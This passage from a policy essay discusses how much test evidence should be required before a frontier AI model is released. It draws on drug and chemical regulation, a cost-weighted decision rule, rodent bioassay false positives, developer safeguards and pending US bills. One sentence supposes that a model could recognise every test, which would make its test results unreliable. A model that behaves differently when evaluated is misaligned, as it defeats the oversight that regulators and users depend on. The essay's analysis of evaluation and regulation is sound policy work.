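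Without a registered plan, a developer could run a test in several ways and publish only a clean result. Suppose a test detects half of dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of acceptable ones. A negative result from a single run has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If the developer instead runs five independent versions and publishes any that comes out clean, a dangerous model will produce at least one clean result 97 percent of the time, and an acceptable model almost always will. The likelihood ratio rises to about 0.97, so the published result provides almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

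Outside replication should be easier in AI than in toxicology, because testers can repeat many evaluations in days. But they need a version of the model without its refusal training and filters, and only the developer can provide that unless the model is public. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design supports the developer's conclusion, which they could do without rerunning the test.

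In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an outsider is also a weak guarantee by itself, since Industrial Bio-Test was an outside laboratory hired by its clients.

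### A rule that weighs the two mistakes

Even an honest, well-designed test can leave a substantial probability that a model is dangerous. Whether to release it then depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur uses a standard result from decision theory:

1. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one.
2. The expected cost of release is the probability that the model is dangerous multiplied by L. The expected cost of delay is the probability that it is acceptable multiplied by 1.
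3. Release is the better choice if the first figure is lower, which means that the odds of danger must be below 1/L.

If L is 100, the odds must be below 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1 percent. The amount of evidence needed depends on the odds before testing. The table shows the largest likelihood ratio that would be low enough and the number of prompts without a harmful answer needed to reach it. As in Kaur's other calculations, the comparison is between an unacceptable harm rate and half that rate.

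| Probability of danger before testing | Largest likelihood ratio | Clean prompts, if 1 in 100 is unacceptable | Clean prompts, if 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No test needed | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 478 | 4,813 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 1,351 | 13,595 |

For an unacceptable rate of one in 10,000, a developer who starts from even odds needs 92,097 clean prompts.

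The rule also shows when an uninformative test should block a release. Such a test does not change the odds that a model is dangerous, so at L = 100 a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous should not be released, while one with a 0.5 percent chance can be. The drug system therefore makes sense for products that are fairly likely to be harmful or that could do great damage. The old chemicals law would make sense only if nearly all chemicals were safe or the damage from a bad one was small.

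People with the same test results can still disagree about release, because L depends on their values as well as on facts. A patient who hopes that AI will speed up medical research will object to delay more than someone who mainly fears a pandemic. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, L could be a million. Suppose the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as acceptable, and a test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of acceptable ones. The test would have to come out negative seven times in a row to justify release. The seven results would also have to be independent, which they would not be if the model recognised every test.

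### What false alarms cost

Demanding strong evidence of safety also keeps harmless products off the market. The best-known figures on how often rodent tests give false positives come from critics of animal testing. Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay’s Flaws*, looked at more than 500 National Toxicology Program studies and found that 259 substances, about half, gave evidence of cancer in at least one group of animals. Of these 259, the programme later classified only 89, about a third, as known or probable human carcinogens, while EPA classified 40 as carcinogens and IARC classified 16.

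Both worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, an animal-rights group. They attribute the false alarms largely to doses high enough to injure cells, which then multiplied faster, and to mechanisms found in rats or mice but not in people. They also cite a comparison of 121 of the programme's studies with published ones, in which the results agreed only 57 percent of the time.

*Moving Forward in Human Cancer Risk Assessment*, a scientific review, also criticises researchers who treat rodent studies as the gold standard for neglecting the many false positives those studies produce. But the count does not show that two thirds of the positive results were wrong. A substance may be missing from an agency's list because the agency never reviewed it, which probably explains much of the gap between 89 and 16. The programme can also list a substance mainly because of animal results,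 so studies of people have not confirmed all 89.

In *Longer Rodent Bioassay*, Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008) replied that waiting for human evidence would mean experimenting on people without their knowledge. They consider it virtually impossible to link a human cancer to a chemical in food, air or water unless the risk is enormous. They also think two-year studies are biased towards negative findings, because tumours may develop later in life.

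A test with many false alarms can still give very informative negative results. According to *Moving forward in carcinogenicity assessment*, a workshop report, every known human carcinogen that has been adequately tested has caused cancer in at least one animal species. This may be partly circular, since researchers are more likely to call a study inadequate if it missed a known carcinogen. But suppose the rodent test detects 95 percent of human carcinogens and wrongly flags 45 percent of harmless substances. If 100 of 1,000 substances cause cancer in people, 500 would test negative, and only 5 of those would be human carcinogens.

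| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes cancer in people | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless to people | 405 | 495 | 900 |

Half the substances test positive, which roughly matches the critics' count, and four out of five of those are harmless. But a negative result lowers the chance that a substance causes cancer from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Whether to ban the 500 substances that tested positive again depends on L, how many times worse a missed carcinogen is than a needless ban. Banning them all would stop 95 carcinogens but also needlessly ban 405 other substances, which is worthwhile if L is more than about 4.3 and easily worthwhile if L is 100. A needless ban does little harm if the substance is a solvent with many safe substitutes, but people could die if it is the only drug for a serious disease.

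Restricting an AI model hurts people who want to use it for legitimate purposes. A filter meant to stop weapons research may block a biologist's ordinary questions about viruses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a larger case from 2026: Anthropic shut down Claude Fable for weeks after the White House barred foreign nationals from using it. When the model returned, new safeguards limited what it could do and sent requests to weaker models more often.

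### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI developers can avoid some of this downside by releasing a model with stronger safeguards, rather than withholding it or releasing it without precautions.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights. The company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with these weapons, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with Opus 4, compared with 25 percent with only the internet.

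In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It released the system with extra monitoring and restrictions.

The cost-based rule helps explain these decisions. Suppose safeguards cost little and would prevent 95 percent of the harm that a dangerous model could do. L falls from 100 to 5, and the developer can release the model if the probability of danger is below about 17 percent. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, L falls to 50 and the limit is about 2 percent. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore needs evidence about how well they work. That evidence usually has to come from another set of negative results,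 from people who tried to get past the safeguards and failed.

In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A developer that acts on its expectations can prepare before a test turns positive, which is valuable if capabilities improve quickly. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and another company could just as easily forecast that its models will stay below the threshold. A company can also rewrite the policy that sets the threshold, as Anthropic did when it replaced its 2025 policy.

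### Doubts about an FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed that governments take these decisions away from the companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for the most advanced models, but also recommends several steps to complete first. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule it out, but they doubt that the drug system would work for AI if regulators simply copied it. They give four main reasons:

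- **The product keeps changing.** A drug is a fixed molecule. Users and other companies can fine-tune an AI model or give it new tools, and it is unclear which changes should require a new approval.
- **Nobody has a good list of the possible harms.** Drug regulators know to check the liver, for example, and have decades of data on how often drugs damage it. AI testers may not imagine the harm that matters. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none that assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.
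- **Regulators may not see all the tests.** FDA knows about a drug trial from the start, because a company has to notify it before giving an experimental drug to people. An AI developer can test a model privately and keep poor records.
- **Developers may avoid the system.** A laboratory could train a model in secret or abroad. Regulators might detect large training runs from the computing power they use, but this becomes harder as training gets more efficient.

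They also point out that a model can be dangerous before anyone applies to release it, because someone could steal it. A failed drug, by contrast, poses little risk on the shelf. A regulator might therefore need to approve large AI training runs as well as releases.

Some of these doubts apply less to the largest developers, because a handful of companies train the most capable models and officials already know who they are. The lack of a good list of harms seems harder to overcome, because a regulator with full access to every test would still lack one.

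The US government now has something like a veto over the release of AI models, but without required experiments. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that President Trump's 2026 executive order on advanced AI rules out any new mandatory licensing of models and sets up a largely voluntary review instead. But OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration then cleared a broad release in July.

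The Cato Institute objects that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. It also opposes FDA-style approval, but considers current practice worse in some ways, because a formal process at least has technical criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal. Five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" in August, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. Without a published standard, a developer cannot know which test would count in its favour, so it has less reason to run a good one.

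Congress is considering three bills that would put a formal system in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
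| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act most closely resembles drug approval regulation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have made developers publish a risk assessment for each new model, but Representative Trahan's office (2026) explains that developers could have redacted the assessment to protect trade secrets or security. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on advanced AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

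### Proof of safety or proof of danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two opposing views of who should carry the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti expects policymakers will need proof that a model is dangerous before they take a step as drastic as pausing development. He therefore wants researchers to design tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

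The two sides disagree partly about what is right and partly about what is politically realistic, so both could be correct. Righetti also thinks that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart would dispute the first claim, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out everything the model can do.

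The Active Site trial came close to the kind of test that Righetti wanted, but the decision its result supports would depend on who has the burden of proof. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices without it, so a regulator who had to prove danger would have no grounds to act. But the confidence interval extended to a 2.6-fold increase, so a developer who had to prove safety would have failed if the largest acceptable increase were a doubling.

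AISI has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. A law that required proof of safety would therefore block every advanced model, including harmless ones. Drug regulators avoid this problem by asking for something a company can deliver, such as an upper bound on the rate of a particular side effect. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to show that a model's help raises a novice's success rate by less than a stated amount.

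Requiring a regulator to prove danger is a worse problem when developers control the evidence. Developers have the model, the logs and the ability to switch off its safeguards, so the regulator would depend on them for much of the proof. They would also benefit from not looking hard for dangers, as chemical companies did under the 1976 law. For a model that could plausibly help cause a catastrophe, the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger, provided that the regulator states in advance what evidence would be enough.
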